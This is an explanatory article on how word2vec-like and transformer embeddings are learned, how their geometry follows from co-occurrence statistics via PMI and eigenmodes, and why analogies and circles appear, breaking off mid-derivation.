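# What learned word embeddings encode, and whether their geometry reveals how a model computes

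## How word embeddings are learned, and what it would mean to read a mechanism from them

A word embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents one word in a computer model of language. The numbers start out random, and training on text adjusts them step by step to reduce a loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts which words appear near which others. Word embeddings became a standard tool after 2013, when a team at Google released the program word2vec. Large language models still start by converting their input into such vectors.

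If we treat the numbers in an embedding as coordinates, each word is a point in a space of hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the points form patterns that nobody designed. Words with similar meanings lie close together, countries and their capitals form rough parallelograms, the twelve months fall roughly on a circle, and the years follow a curve. These patterns alone don't show how the model computes. Some models with a circle of months may work out dates by moving round it, but the circle could also be a by-product of seasonal patterns in the training text and play no part in how the model handles dates.

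### From neighbouring words to vectors

Methods for learning word embeddings rest on the distributional hypothesis, an idea from 1950s linguistics that words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, credit it to Joos, Harris and Firth and illustrate it with the word "ongchoi". A reader who doesn't know the word but sees it near "garlic", "rice" and "salty", which also appear near "spinach" and "chard", will guess that it names a leafy green.

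The simplest way to put the hypothesis into numbers is to make a table with a row and a column for every word in the vocabulary, and count how often each pair of words appears within a few words of each other. These counts are the text's co-occurrence statistics. In Jurafsky and Martin's sample from Wikipedia, "cherry" appears near "pie" 442 times and near "computer" twice, while "digital" appears near "pie" 5 times and near "computer" 1,670 times. Each row has tens of thousands of entries, most of them zeros. A word embedding also represents a word by the contexts it appears in, but uses between 50 and 1,000 numbers, nearly all of them non-zero.

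The embeddings form the embedding matrix, which has one row per word. The model uses it as a lookup table, fetching the row at the word's position in the vocabulary. Textbooks often write this step as multiplication by a "one-hot" vector, which is all zeros except for a 1 at the word's position, but the result is the same row.

Word2vec learns the rows without ever building the table of counts. Its best-known version, skip-gram with negative sampling, trains a classifier on an artificial task. The program moves through the text word by word. When it reaches "apricot" in "a tablespoon of apricot jam", it treats the words in a small window around "apricot" as true neighbours, and for each true neighbour it draws k random words from the vocabulary as false ones. The classifier has to tell the two apart. Every word has two vectors for this purpose, a word vector for when it is the current word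 and a context vector for when it is a candidate neighbour. The classifier's estimate that a candidate with context vector c is a true neighbour of a word with word vector w is

σ(c · w), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here c · w is the inner product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. The function σ turns any number into a probability, so that an inner product of 0 gives 0.5, an inner product of 2 gives 0.88 and one of −2 gives 0.12. For one true neighbour c and k random words with context vectors n₁ to nₖ, the loss is

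L = −log σ(c · w) − [log σ(−n₁ · w) + … + log σ(−nₖ · w)].

This is the objective from *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013), with the sign reversed so that lower is better. Each training step moves w towards c, by an amount proportional to the classifier's error on the true neighbour, and away from the context vectors of the random words. The context vectors move in the same way. Mikolov and colleagues found that 5 to 20 random words per true neighbour worked well on small datasets, and that 2 to 5 could be enough on large ones. They drew the random words in proportion to word frequency raised to the power 3/4, which picks rare words slightly more often than sampling by frequency alone.

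*word2vec Explained* (Goldberg and Levy, 2014) points out that without the random words, the loss has a useless solution, in which all the vectors are identical and long and the classifier labels every pair a true neighbour. The paper also suggests why each word needs two vectors. The word "dog" rarely appears near another "dog", so the classifier should give that pair a low probability. If "dog" had only one vector v, the inner product would be v · v, which is never negative, so the estimated probability could not fall below one half. After training, most users keep the word vectors and discard the context vectors, though some add the two together.

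Training gives similar vectors to words that appear in similar contexts, which is roughly how the vectors come to reflect the distributional hypothesis. The vectors for "spinach" and "chard" both move towards the context vectors of "garlic" and "rice", so they end up near each other even if the two words never occur in the same sentence. Goldberg and Levy called this account "very hand-wavy", and when they asked why the method produces good vectors, they answered, "We don't really know." Later theory has answered much of this question by working out which function of the co-occurrence statistics the loss drives the inner products to match.

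GloVe (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014), the other widely used method of that period, fits the vectors directly to the non-zero entries in the table of counts, without a classifier. For each pair of words that occur together, it brings the inner product of a word vector and a context vector, plus a constant for each word, close to the logarithm of the pair's count.

### Where the embeddings sit in a language model

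Modern language models are transformers, networks that predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. A transformer starts with the same kind of lookup table and fetches one row for each input token. Many designs then add a second vector that marks the token's position in the text.

The resulting vector is the starting value of what Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. At each position in the text, the residual stream is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added so far. Each layer has two parts. Attention copies information from earlier positions into the current one, and a feedforward network transforms the vector at each position separately. Jurafsky and Martin give 12 to 96 layers as a common range, with more in recent models. The output matrix,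 or unembedding, is a second table with one vector per token. After the last layer, the model scores every token in the vocabulary by taking the inner product of the final residual-stream vector with that token's output vector, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

So a transformer also has two vectors per token, one for reading and one for predicting. Some models save memory by using a single table for both, which is called weight tying. GPT-2 and the Gemma models do this, and *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) reports that Llama-3.2 and SmolLM2 do too. DeepSeek-V3 and OLMo 2 keep separate tables. Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters use one table, and those with 8 billion or more use two.

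Whether the tables are shared or separate affects what a picture of "the embeddings" shows. *Representational Capacity* (2026) compared each token's two vectors in several models with separate tables and found them close to perpendicular, which means they have little in common. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) tested which of the two tables a shared table resembles more. They took a tied and an untied version of the model OLMo-1B, found the linear map that best aligned each pair of tables, and measured how well the vectors then matched on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The shared table scored 0.72 against the untied model's output table and 0.53 against its input table. The two versions had trained on somewhat different text, so this comparison alone can't isolate the effect of tying. But Lopardo and colleagues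 also found that early in training the shared table receives much larger adjustments from the output side than from the input side, and that scaling up the input side's adjustments reduced the bias towards the output table. The geometry of a tied table may therefore reflect how the model predicts tokens more than how it reads them.

The distinction between static and contextual vectors matters more for the evidence on mechanism. The rows of the embedding matrix are static, so a word has the same vector in every sentence. Vectors higher up in the residual stream are contextual. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of "it" in "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired" and in the same sentence with "wide" in place of "tired". The embedding matrix has one vector for "it" in both sentences. In later layers, the vectors at a word's position can differ between sentences because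 attention has brought in information from the surrounding text. In a model that reads strictly from left to right, the vector at "it" cannot reflect "tired" or "wide", which come later, so the reference can only be resolved at a later position. By the top layers, a vector is usually more closely related to the next token than to the input token.

Much of the best-known evidence about circles and lines in language models comes from contextual vectors. Finding a circle of months in layer 10 does not show whether the embedding matrix already contained it or the first ten layers produced it.

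### Measuring the geometry

The inner product of two vectors depends on both the angle between them and their lengths. Frequent words tend to have longer count vectors, which inflates their inner products with other vectors. Cosine similarity removes the effect of length by dividing the inner product by both lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Using three columns of the Wikipedia counts, Jurafsky and Martin get a cosine of 0.996 between "digital" and "information" and 0.018 between "cherry" and "information".

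A small invented example shows how the other tools work. Let four months have two-dimensional vectors: January (2, 1), February (1, 2), July (−2, −1) and August (−1, −2). The inner product of January and February is 2×1 + 1×2 = 4. Both vectors have length √5, so their cosine is 4/5, or 0.8. January and July point in exactly opposite directions and have a cosine of −1. The Gram matrix lists the inner products of all pairs:

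| | January | February | July | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 5 | 4 | −5 | −4 |
| February | 4 | 5 | −4 | −5 |
| July | −5 | −4 | 5 | 4 |
| August | −4 | −5 | 4 | 5 |

Every length, angle and distance among the four points follows from this table. For instance, the squared distance between January and February is 5 + 5 − 2×4 = 2. The table doesn't record orientation. Rotating all four vectors by the same angle, or reflecting them, changes their coordinates but not the Gram matrix, so the third or the fortieth number in an embedding usually has no meaning of its own. Elhage and colleagues similarly note that a transformer would behave exactly as before if one rotated its whole residual stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it.

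Principal component analysis (PCA) picks a convenient orientation for viewing the points. It moves their average to the origin, finds the direction along which they spread out most, then finds the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. In the example, the first direction is the diagonal (1, 1), which accounts for 90% of the total spread and separates the two winter months from the two summer ones. The second direction, (1, −1), accounts for the remaining 10% and separates January from February and July from August.

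Researchers usually plot real embeddings along only two or three directions. Mikolov and colleagues did this with 1,000-dimensional vectors for countries and capitals, and the two groups formed an orderly arrangement even though the training had supplied no information about what a capital is. Such a plot accurately shows the directions it keeps, but it can leave out most of the space, and a direction along which the vectors vary little may still matter a great deal to the model's computation.

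### Three claims about a shape

Suppose someone plots the embeddings of the months and finds a circle. Discussions of embeddings often conflate three different claims about such a circle.

The weakest claim is that the circle is present in the vectors. Supporting it requires only the vectors and a fair comparison, such as checking that random vectors, or the same vectors with the month names shuffled, do not give an equally good circle. If the order of the months can be recovered from the vectors, the vectors encode it, whether or not the model uses it.

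A further claim, that the data and the loss explain the circle, can't be established by a good plot. It needs either a derivation that starts from the co-occurrence statistics and the loss and arrives at a circle, preferably with details that nobody had put in, or a training experiment in which someone alters the text and the shape changes as the theory predicts. There is a general reason to expect explanations of this kind to succeed, at least for word2vec and GloVe, because the statistics of the corpus are, as Pennington and colleagues observe, the main source of information for any method that learns word vectors from unlabelled text.

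Of the three claims, only the claim that the model computes with the circle is about mechanism, and it needs evidence from the running model. The course slides *Intro to Interpretability* (2025) give the usual test, which is that a component matters to an output if changing or removing it changes the model's behaviour. Suppose a model correctly answers that March comes four months after November. An experimenter could take the vector at "November", rotate it a twelfth of a turn in the plane of the circle, to where December lies, and let the model continue. If the model uses the position on the circle to compute the answer, the answer should become April.

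That would be good evidence that the model uses the circle, but it would not show how the model calculates the answer. A model that adds angles would answer April, and so would one that recognises the altered vector as "December" and retrieves a memorised answer for "December plus four". To tell these methods apart, the experimenter has to follow the calculation into the layers, find a step that only one of the methods contains, and change that step.

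These claims are compatible. The statistics of the text can fully explain the circle, and the model can still compute with it, since training may well use whatever structure the text makes easy to learn. But the model could also answer questions about dates without using the circle. Explaining where the circle came from is therefore not evidence for or against the model using it.

Word2vec is a special case because it has no hidden mechanism to find. Its formula gives the whole computation, which is one inner product between a word vector and a context vector, followed by the sigmoid function σ. The model never moves around a circle or solves an analogy. Mikolov and colleagues subtracted the vector for "Spain" from the vector for "Madrid", added the vector for "France", and found that the nearest word vector was the one for "Paris". They did this arithmetic themselves on vectors taken out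 of the model, so the result is about what the vectors encode.

Elhage and colleagues describe the closest equivalent among transformers, a model with no layers. It looks up a token's embedding and multiplies it by the output matrix. The embedding and output matrices are the entire computation, and at best they approximate how often each token follows each other token. In a model with layers, the embedding matrix holds only the starting values of the computation, and experiments on the layers are needed to tell whether they use a shape found in that matrix.

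## What minimising the loss writes into word vectors

Word2vec computes only inner products, so explaining its geometry means finding the value that the loss pushes each inner product towards. Levy and Goldberg found that value in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014) by splitting the loss into one part for each pair of words and minimising each part separately.

### The target for a single pair

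Take a word w and a candidate neighbour c, and write x for the inner product of their vectors. During training this pair comes up in two ways. As a true pair, it comes up with frequency P(w,c), its share of all the word–neighbour pairs in the text. It also comes up as a false pair, whenever the program is at w and happens to draw c at random. There are k random draws for each true pair, so this happens with frequency k·P(w)·P(c), where P(w) and P(c) are the shares of pairs that contain w as the current word and c as the neighbour. The part of the loss that depends on x is therefore

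ℓ(x) = −P(w,c) log σ(x) − k P(w) P(c) log σ(−x).

A larger x lowers the first term and raises the second. The derivative of log σ(x) is σ(−x), and the derivative of log σ(−x) is −σ(x), so the slope of ℓ is zero when

P(w,c) σ(−x) = k P(w) P(c) σ(x).

Dividing σ(x) by σ(−x) gives eˣ. Rearranging and taking logarithms, we get

x = log [P(w,c) / (P(w) P(c))] − log k.

The first term is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words, the logarithm of the ratio between how often they co-occur and how often they would by chance. It is zero for unrelated words and negative for words that co-occur less often than chance predicts. Computational linguists had used PMI to measure word association since 1990, long before word2vec.

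Suppose w and c each make up 1% of the text, so P(w) = P(c) = 0.01, and P(w,c) = 0.0004. By chance alone, the pair would have a frequency of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The pair occurs four times as often as that, so its PMI is log 4 = 1.386. With k = 5, the target for the inner product is 1.386 − log 5 = −0.223.

The two words are associated, but their target inner product is negative because, with five random draws for every true neighbour, the pair appears as a false one five times for every four times as a true one. The classifier's estimate at the target is σ(−0.223) = 0.444, or 4/9, which is the proportion of true cases. Subtracting log k lowers every target by the same amount, so it doesn't change their order. Levy and Goldberg assumed that the program draws random words in proportion to their frequency. Word2vec actually uses frequency raised to the power of 3/4, and they note that one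 can adjust P(c) in the formula to match.

### Too few dimensions

This derivation assumes that each inner product can take its best value independently of the others. Levy and Goldberg state that this requires vectors with enough dimensions to reproduce the whole table of targets exactly. In practice they have far fewer. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the word and context vectors together contain 4 million numbers, which have to produce 100 million inner products. Most pairs will miss their targets, and training has to trade off the errors on different pairs.

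*What the Vec?* (2018) sets out the gradient of the loss, which gives some idea of the compromise. Each context word pulls on a word vector with a force equal to a weight times an error. The weight is P(w,c) + k P(w) P(c), so frequent pairs and pairs of frequent words matter most. The error is the difference between two probabilities, σ(target) and σ(current inner product). Because the error compares probabilities, word2vec can handle pairs that never occur together. Their PMI is log 0, or minus infinity, which no finite vectors can match, but σ of minus infinity is 0. Once the inner product has fallen to −5, the classifier's estimate is 0.007, so little error remains.

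Levy and Goldberg trained word2vec on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of about 190,000, and measured how far the loss ended from its best possible value. With k = 5, the gap was 39% for 100-dimensional vectors, 36% for 500 dimensions and 7% for 1,000.

They also made vectors without training, by computing PMI − log k for every pair, replacing negative values with zero, and compressing the table into short vectors by least squares. They justified dropping the negative values by remarking that people easily connect Canada with snow but find it hard to think of words that don't go with Canada. At 100 dimensions and k = 5, these vectors were 96% away from the best loss, much further than word2vec's. Yet distance from the best loss was evidently a poor guide to how useful the vectors were, since factorised vectors of this kind could do at least as well as word2vec's on tests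 of word similarity, though they did worse on analogies.

So the 2014 result gives the target for each pair, but not the compromise that results when the vectors are too short to match every target. Finding the best compromise when some pairs count more than others is NP-hard in general, so no efficient exact method is known.

### An approximate loss with an exact solution

*Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by first simplifying the loss, then solving the simplified version with a limit on the number of dimensions. Levy and Goldberg had solved the exact loss without that limit. The paper also uses a single vector for each word as both its word vector and its context vector.

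The loss for a true pair is −log σ(x), which is the same as log(1 + e⁻ˣ). Near x = 0 it is close to a parabola:

log(1 + e⁻ˣ) ≈ log 2 − x/2 + x²/8.

At x = 1 the exact value is 0.313 and the parabola gives 0.318. At x = 4 the exact value is 0.018 and the parabola gives 0.693, so the approximation is only good for inner products of modest size. *The Spectral Underpinning of word2vec* (2020) had already used an expansion of the loss around zero to argue that word2vec behaves much like a spectral method, which computes its answer from the singular vectors of a matrix.

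With the parabola in place of the logarithm, and one random word per true neighbour (k = 1), the best inner product for words i and j is

M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / [½ (Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)].

The numerator is the pair's excess over chance, and the denominator is the average of its actual and its chance frequency. For the pair in the example, M* = 0.0003 / 0.00025 = 1.2. The exact loss with k = 1 has its minimum at the PMI, 1.386. The two quantities are related by

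PMI = M* + M*³/12 + M*⁵/80 + …

and so they nearly coincide for weakly associated words. A larger k multiplies PᵢPⱼ wherever it appears. With k = 5 the example gives −0.222, almost the same as the exact target of −0.223. The big difference is at the extremes. M* always lies between −2 and 2, so a pair that never co-occurs has an entry of −2 instead of minus infinity.

Even with parabolas, frequent pairs would still count more than rare ones. Karkada and colleagues weighted each pair by 1/(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ), which makes all pairs count equally. Word2vec achieves a similar effect more crudely by randomly skipping some occurrences of very common words. Apart from constants, the loss is now the sum of (wᵢ · wⱼ − M*ᵢⱼ)² over all pairs, and minimising it is a standard problem in linear algebra.

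The solution uses the eigenmodes of M*. Each eigenmode consists of an eigenvector v, which assigns one number to every word, and an eigenvalue λ, which says how much of the table the pattern explains. Adding up all the modes gives back the table:

M*ᵢⱼ = λ₁ v₁(i) v₁(j) + λ₂ v₂(i) v₂(j) + …

A classical result, the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, says that the best approximation with d dimensions keeps the d largest modes and drops the rest. The embedding of word i is therefore

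wᵢ = (√λ₁ v₁(i), √λ₂ v₂(i), …, √λ_d v_d(i)),

up to a rotation or reflection of the whole space. Everything in this formula comes from the co-occurrence statistics and the settings of the training program.

An invented table for four words shows what the formula does.

| M* | cherry | pie | digital | computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 1.2 | 1.0 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| pie | 1.0 | 1.2 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
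| digital | −0.9 | −0.9 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| computer | −0.9 | −0.9 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

The largest eigenvalue is 4, with eigenvector (½, ½, −½, −½). A one-dimensional embedding multiplies this eigenvector by √4, which puts "cherry" and "pie" at 1 and "digital" and "computer" at −1. Their inner products are 1 within a topic and −1 across topics, so these four numbers reproduce all sixteen entries of the matrix to within 0.2. The next mode, with eigenvalue 0.4, has the same value for every word and raises every inner product by 0.1. Only the two smallest modes, with eigenvalues of 0.2 each, distinguish "cherry" from "pie" and "digital" from "computer". A model with only one or two dimensions therefore gives "cherry" and "pie" exactly the same vector.

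The formula needs the eigenvalues it keeps to be positive, because the square root of a negative number is not real. In the table that Karkada and colleagues computed from Wikipedia for 10,000 words, 4,795 eigenvalues were zero or positive. A model with 200 dimensions keeps only the 200 largest, so it uses none of the negative ones.

### Why the large modes come first

The formula gives only the minimum of the simplified loss. Karkada and colleagues also worked out the path training takes towards that minimum, assuming that the vectors start very small and that each training step is tiny and uses the statistics of the whole text.

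Let a(t) be the size of one mode in the embeddings at time t, meaning the sum of the squares of all the words' coordinates along that direction. In the simplest case it follows the equation

da/dt = a (λ − a).

This is logistic growth, familiar from models of populations with limited food. While a is small, it grows exponentially at the rate λ. As it approaches λ the growth slows, and it stops when a = λ, the value in the closed-form solution. A mode that starts at a small size a₀ is about halfway there at time

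t ≈ (1/λ) ln(λ/a₀).

A large eigenvalue greatly shortens this time. If every mode in the four-word example starts at 0.0001, the topic mode (λ = 4) is halfway at about t = 2.6, the mode shared by all the words (λ = 0.4) at about 21, and the two fine distinctions (λ = 0.2) at about 38. The model finishes separating food from computing before it visibly starts to separate "cherry" from "pie". A plot of the loss looks like a staircase, with one drop for each new mode.

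The equation holds as it stands only if the starting vectors already line up with the eigenvectors of M*. Random vectors don't, which is why the theory needs them to start small. Karkada and colleagues argue that tiny random vectors turn towards the leading eigenvectors while still tiny, and then follow the same course as aligned ones. The argument becomes exact as their starting size shrinks to zero. It is not quite a full proof, because the researchers drop some terms that become small in that limit and leave a rigorous bound on them for later work.

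Stopping training early therefore has much the same effect as using fewer dimensions. Either way, the vectors contain only the largest modes.

### The match with trained word2vec

To test whether the simplified model still resembles word2vec, Karkada and colleagues trained both on 2 billion words of Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 and 200 dimensions. They also used the least-squares method to compute vectors directly from three tables (M*, PMI, and PMI with its negative values set to zero). They scored all of these vectors on a standard set of analogy questions and on MEN and WordSim353, two collections of word pairs that people have ranked by similarity. The score on these two collections is the correlation between the human ranking and the ranking by inner product.

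| Vectors | Analogies correct | MEN | WordSim353 |
|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 68.0% | 0.744 | 0.698 |
| Simplified model, trained | 65.1% | 0.755 | 0.682 |
| Computed from M* | 66.3% | 0.755 | 0.683 |
| Computed from PMI, negatives set to zero | 50.6% | 0.740 | 0.690 |
| Computed from PMI | 8.4% | 0.448 | 0.221 |

Vectors computed from M* without any training came within two percentage points of word2vec on analogies. Computing them took about ten minutes on a home graphics card, while the benchmark training runs took twelve hours. Plain PMI scored very poorly, although it is the exact target of the word2vec loss. A least-squares fit to PMI mostly fits pairs that almost never co-occur, whose PMI values are hugely negative, while the word2vec loss gives errors on those pairs almost no weight.

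The similarity scores are weak evidence for the theory, since PMI with its negatives removed also comes within 0.01 of word2vec on both tests. Comparing the vectors directly gives stronger evidence. In both word2vec and the simplified model, the three directions of greatest spread correspond to biography, government and geography, which are common subjects on Wikipedia. For example, the words nearest to the second direction include "government" and "council" in both models. Later directions also match closely, apart from small changes of order, whereas those from PMI without negatives start to differ. By about the hundredth direction, the nearest words no longer have an obvious theme in any of the models.

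Karkada and colleagues also tested the two simplifications separately, on a smaller collection of news and general American English. Replacing the loss with its parabola barely changed how the modes grew, except that the vectors kept growing late in training under the exact loss. The equal weighting produced the clean staircase. In ordinary word2vec the modes mix a little as they grow, so the separate steps are an idealisation, though a fairly good one.

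The theory covers only the version with a single vector per word. The comparison used one random word (k = 1), fewer than Mikolov and colleagues recommended. Its 10,000-word vocabulary left out nearly half of the analogy questions. Karkada and colleagues did not test GloVe.

### From word pairs to next tokens

A language model predicts the next token from all the text before it, so each column in its table of associations now stands for a context, a particular stretch of preceding text. Each row still stands for a token. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, analysed a simplified language model with such a table. The model keeps the output matrix, but instead of layers it has a separate vector for each context, which training can set to anything. Its scores are still inner products. The theory's token vectors come from the output matrix,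 so it does not directly describe the input embeddings of a model with separate input and output tables.

The table that these vectors approximate is crude, because it records only whether a token ever follows a context, not how often. Each context has a column, which starts with a 1 for every token that follows the context at least once in the training text and a 0 for every other token. The column's average is then subtracted from each entry. With a vocabulary of ten tokens and a context that four of them can follow, those four get 0.6 and the other six get −0.4.

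After very long training, token frequencies stop affecting the directions of the vectors. If a token never follows a context, the model can always lower its loss further by lowering that token's score. The gap in score between possible and impossible next tokens therefore grows without limit, while the differences among possible tokens settle at finite values that reflect their frequencies. Eventually the gap is so much larger than these differences that it alone determines the vectors' directions.

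The table is not square, so it has singular modes instead of eigenmodes. Each singular mode has one pattern over the tokens, another over the contexts, and a size called the singular value. The token vectors are the token patterns scaled by the square roots of the singular values, again up to rotation, which is the same form as the word2vec solution. The centred table of ones and zeros is a proxy for the exact limit. A proof shows that it is a good proxy in symmetric cases, and experiments support its use in other cases.

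Zhao and Thrampoulidis also obtained the same logistic growth, in which each mode appears at a time inversely proportional to its singular value, but they had to replace cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, with squared error. In their simulations with cross-entropy, the modes grow in the same order, but they have no formula for that growth.

They illustrated the theory with sentences of the form "The organism that [attribute] is [subject]". The largest mode of the table separated plants from animals, and the next one separated mammals from other animals. A two-layer transformer, which the theory doesn't strictly cover, learned these distinctions in roughly that order. It distinguished animals from plants by its twentieth pass through the data, but mastered narrower groups, such as things that live in water, only somewhere between the fortieth and the two-hundredth pass.

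In more natural text, a single mode rarely matched a recognisable category. Zhao and Thrampoulidis found clearer groups by collecting words that had the same pattern of plus and minus signs across the five to seven largest modes. In small samples of children's stories and Wikipedia articles, these groups included past-tense verbs, proper names, months and numbers. The method also found meaningful groups in GPT-2's embedding table. But building and factorising the table of contexts for GPT-2's training text would have taken too much computation, so they took the modes from GPT-2's own vectors. The GPT-2 result therefore doesn't test whether the theory could have predicted these groups from the text.

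This model idealises a real transformer in several ways. The proofs need at least as many dimensions as there are tokens in the vocabulary, while GPT-2 has 768 dimensions for about 50,000 tokens. Zhao and Thrampoulidis suspect that a model with fewer dimensions keeps the largest modes, as word2vec does, and one did so in a small simulation with three dimensions and squared error. The theory also describes the end point of unlimited training, which no real model reaches.

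The freedom of the context vectors is the idealisation I would expect to matter most for meaning.

A transformer must use the same layers to compute the vector for every context, so contexts made of similar words can get similar vectors even when different tokens follow them. In the simplified model, contexts are alike only if they share next tokens, and long contexts rarely do, because most occur once and have a single continuation. *Beyond Co-occurence* points out that if every context has one next token and all tokens are equally common, the theory predicts that the model will place all tokens equally far apart, with "red" no closer to "blue" than to "circle". Trained language models clearly place related words closer together than unrelated ones.

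Zhao and Thrampoulidis reply that training never looks like this in practice. A language model learns to predict the next token at every position, including after only two or three words. Short contexts recur with many different continuations, so they supply the shared next tokens that long contexts lack. But short contexts may not account for all the structure in a trained model. *Structure Before Collapse* (2026) studies artificial training sets in which every context has only one next token, to find out when similarities of meaning emerge without help from co-occurrence.

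Karkada and colleagues compare word2vec with next-token prediction by the size of the table of statistics each depends on. Word2vec depends on statistics of word pairs. Predicting a token from the L − 1 tokens before it involves the joint statistics of L tokens, which form an L-dimensional table that is astronomically large and almost entirely empty. Nobody has a closed-form solution for how a transformer compresses this table.

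Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, point out that in the simple models, if M* has no negative eigenvalues and the embeddings have enough dimensions, their Gram matrix is M* itself, so the table of associations fixes the whole geometry. With fewer dimensions, the vectors hold a compressed copy of the table that keeps its largest patterns. A parallelogram or a circle in such a model must therefore come from those patterns, and anyone with the text can calculate it without training the model.

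## Why analogies, circles and maps appear in the vectors

A word2vec-like model keeps the largest eigenmodes of its table of associations, so to explain a shape in the vectors, we need to find a pattern in the table whose eigenmodes have that shape. Attributes that many words share, such as gender, produce parallelograms. Words for points in time or space produce circles, curves and maps, and categories nested inside one another produce finer and finer splits.

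### Analogies from shared attributes

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, treat each word as a set of two-valued attributes, such as royal or not royal, male or female, singular or plural. They assume that each attribute independently affects how often two words occur together. Each attribute k has a strength sₖ between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, where both values of an attribute are equally common, the attribute multiplies a pair's co-occurrence by 1 + sₖ if the two words share a value and by 1 − sₖ if they don't.

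Let royalty have a strength of 0.9 and gender a strength of 0.4. "King" and "queen" agree on royalty and disagree on gender, so they co-occur 1.9 × 0.6 = 1.14 times as often as chance predicts. The ratios for all pairs are:

| | man | woman | king | queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 2.66 | 1.14 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| woman | 1.14 | 2.66 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| king | 0.14 | 0.06 | 2.66 | 1.14 |
| queen | 0.06 | 0.14 | 1.14 | 2.66 |

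PMI is the logarithm of these ratios, and the logarithm turns the product of the two factors into a sum. Write r = +1 for royal words and −1 for the others, and g = +1 for female words and −1 for male ones. Then

PMI(i, j) = −0.92 + 1.47 rᵢrⱼ + 0.42 gᵢgⱼ,

where the coefficient of each attribute is ½ log[(1 + s)/(1 − s)]. Each term is an eigenmode. The constant term has a negative eigenvalue, so a model with one vector per word leaves it out. It would add the same number to every word's vector anyway. The royalty mode has an eigenvalue of 4 × 1.47 = 5.89 and the gender mode one of 1.69, which gives these two-dimensional embeddings:

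- man: (−1.21, −0.65)
- woman: (−1.21, 0.65)
- king: (1.21, −0.65)
- queen: (1.21, 0.65)

The first coordinate of king − man + woman is 1.21 + 1.21 − 1.21 = 1.21, and the second is −0.65 + 0.65 + 0.65 = 0.65, which is exactly the vector for "queen". In this model, the result holds whatever values replace 0.9 and 0.4, and for any number of attributes, as long as the embeddings have a dimension for each attribute.

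With only one dimension, the model keeps the royalty mode and drops gender. "King" and "queen" are both at 1.21, and "man" and "woman" are both at −1.21, so the analogy question has two equally good answers. Each further dimension lets the model separate words along one more attribute. This fits the results Korchinski and colleagues got with vectors they computed from Wikipedia. Accuracy on analogies rose as they added dimensions, at different rates for different kinds of analogy.

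Without the logarithm, the table of ratios has a fourth mode, an interaction between the two attributes, which is positive for "queen" and "man" and negative for "king" and "woman". The eigenvalues are 4 for the constant mode, 3.6 for royalty, 1.6 for gender and 1.44 for the interaction. Embeddings made from the first three modes still form a perfect parallelogram, but with all four, king − man + woman is closer to "king" than to "queen". On Wikipedia, too, embeddings computed from the logarithms did better on analogies than those computed from the ratios.

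Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, give a formula for how much damage such an interaction does. They study networks trained on labelled examples, but the formula fits any four points with this symmetry. The cosine between the step from "man" to "woman" and the step from "king" to "queen" is

(1 − ν) / (1 + ν),

where ν is the eigenvalue of the interaction divided by that of gender. With PMI there is no interaction, so the cosine is 1 and the steps are parallel. With the raw ratios ν is 0.9, and the cosine falls to 0.05, which is nearly perpendicular. The table M* from the simplified word2vec model comes in between, with a cosine of 0.34 if the embeddings keep all its positive modes. M* only stays close to PMI for weak associations, and the ones in this example are strong. Yang and colleagues remark that trained networks seldom reach perfect parallelism.

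Real vocabularies are also much less regular than the model assumes. Many combinations of attributes have no word, and how often two words co-occur depends on much besides their attributes. Korchinski and colleagues show why analogies can still work. An attribute's eigenvalue grows in proportion to the number of words, because every word contributes to it, whereas the disturbance from random noise grows only with the square root of that number. In one simulation with 12 attributes and 4,096 possible words, they kept 15% of the words and added noise to the remaining co-occurrence counts. Analogies still worked very well in embeddings with at least 12 dimensions. Adding many more dimensions eventually makes analogies work less well, because the extra dimensions contain mostly noise.

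The same argument explains a puzzling result from 2020. Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos removed from a corpus every sentence that contained both words of a pair such as "king" and "queen", and the analogies persisted. Korchinski and colleagues did a similar test on their Wikipedia table, erasing the entries for all the pairs in a family of analogies, and accuracy barely fell. The gender difference between "king" and "queen" comes from how each word co-occurs with the whole vocabulary of gendered words, and the entry for the pair contributes very little.

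The model does not account for words with several meanings, such as "bank", whose neighbours come from unrelated topics. Attributes that apply to only some words are less of a problem. "Table" has no gender, for example, but Korchinski and colleagues found that adding a neutral third value leaves the modes behind the analogies almost unchanged.

### The earlier explanation through paraphrase

Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, had already derived analogies from PMI without assuming any attributes. Their central idea is that two sets of words paraphrase each other if the same words tend to appear around each set. For example, "king" might paraphrase {man, royal}. On this view, "man is to king as woman is to queen" means that {king, woman} paraphrases {man, queen}.

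Each word has a long PMI vector, which is its row in the table of associations. Allen and Hospedales proved that

PMI(queen) = PMI(king) − PMI(man) + PMI(woman) + paraphrase error + dependence error.

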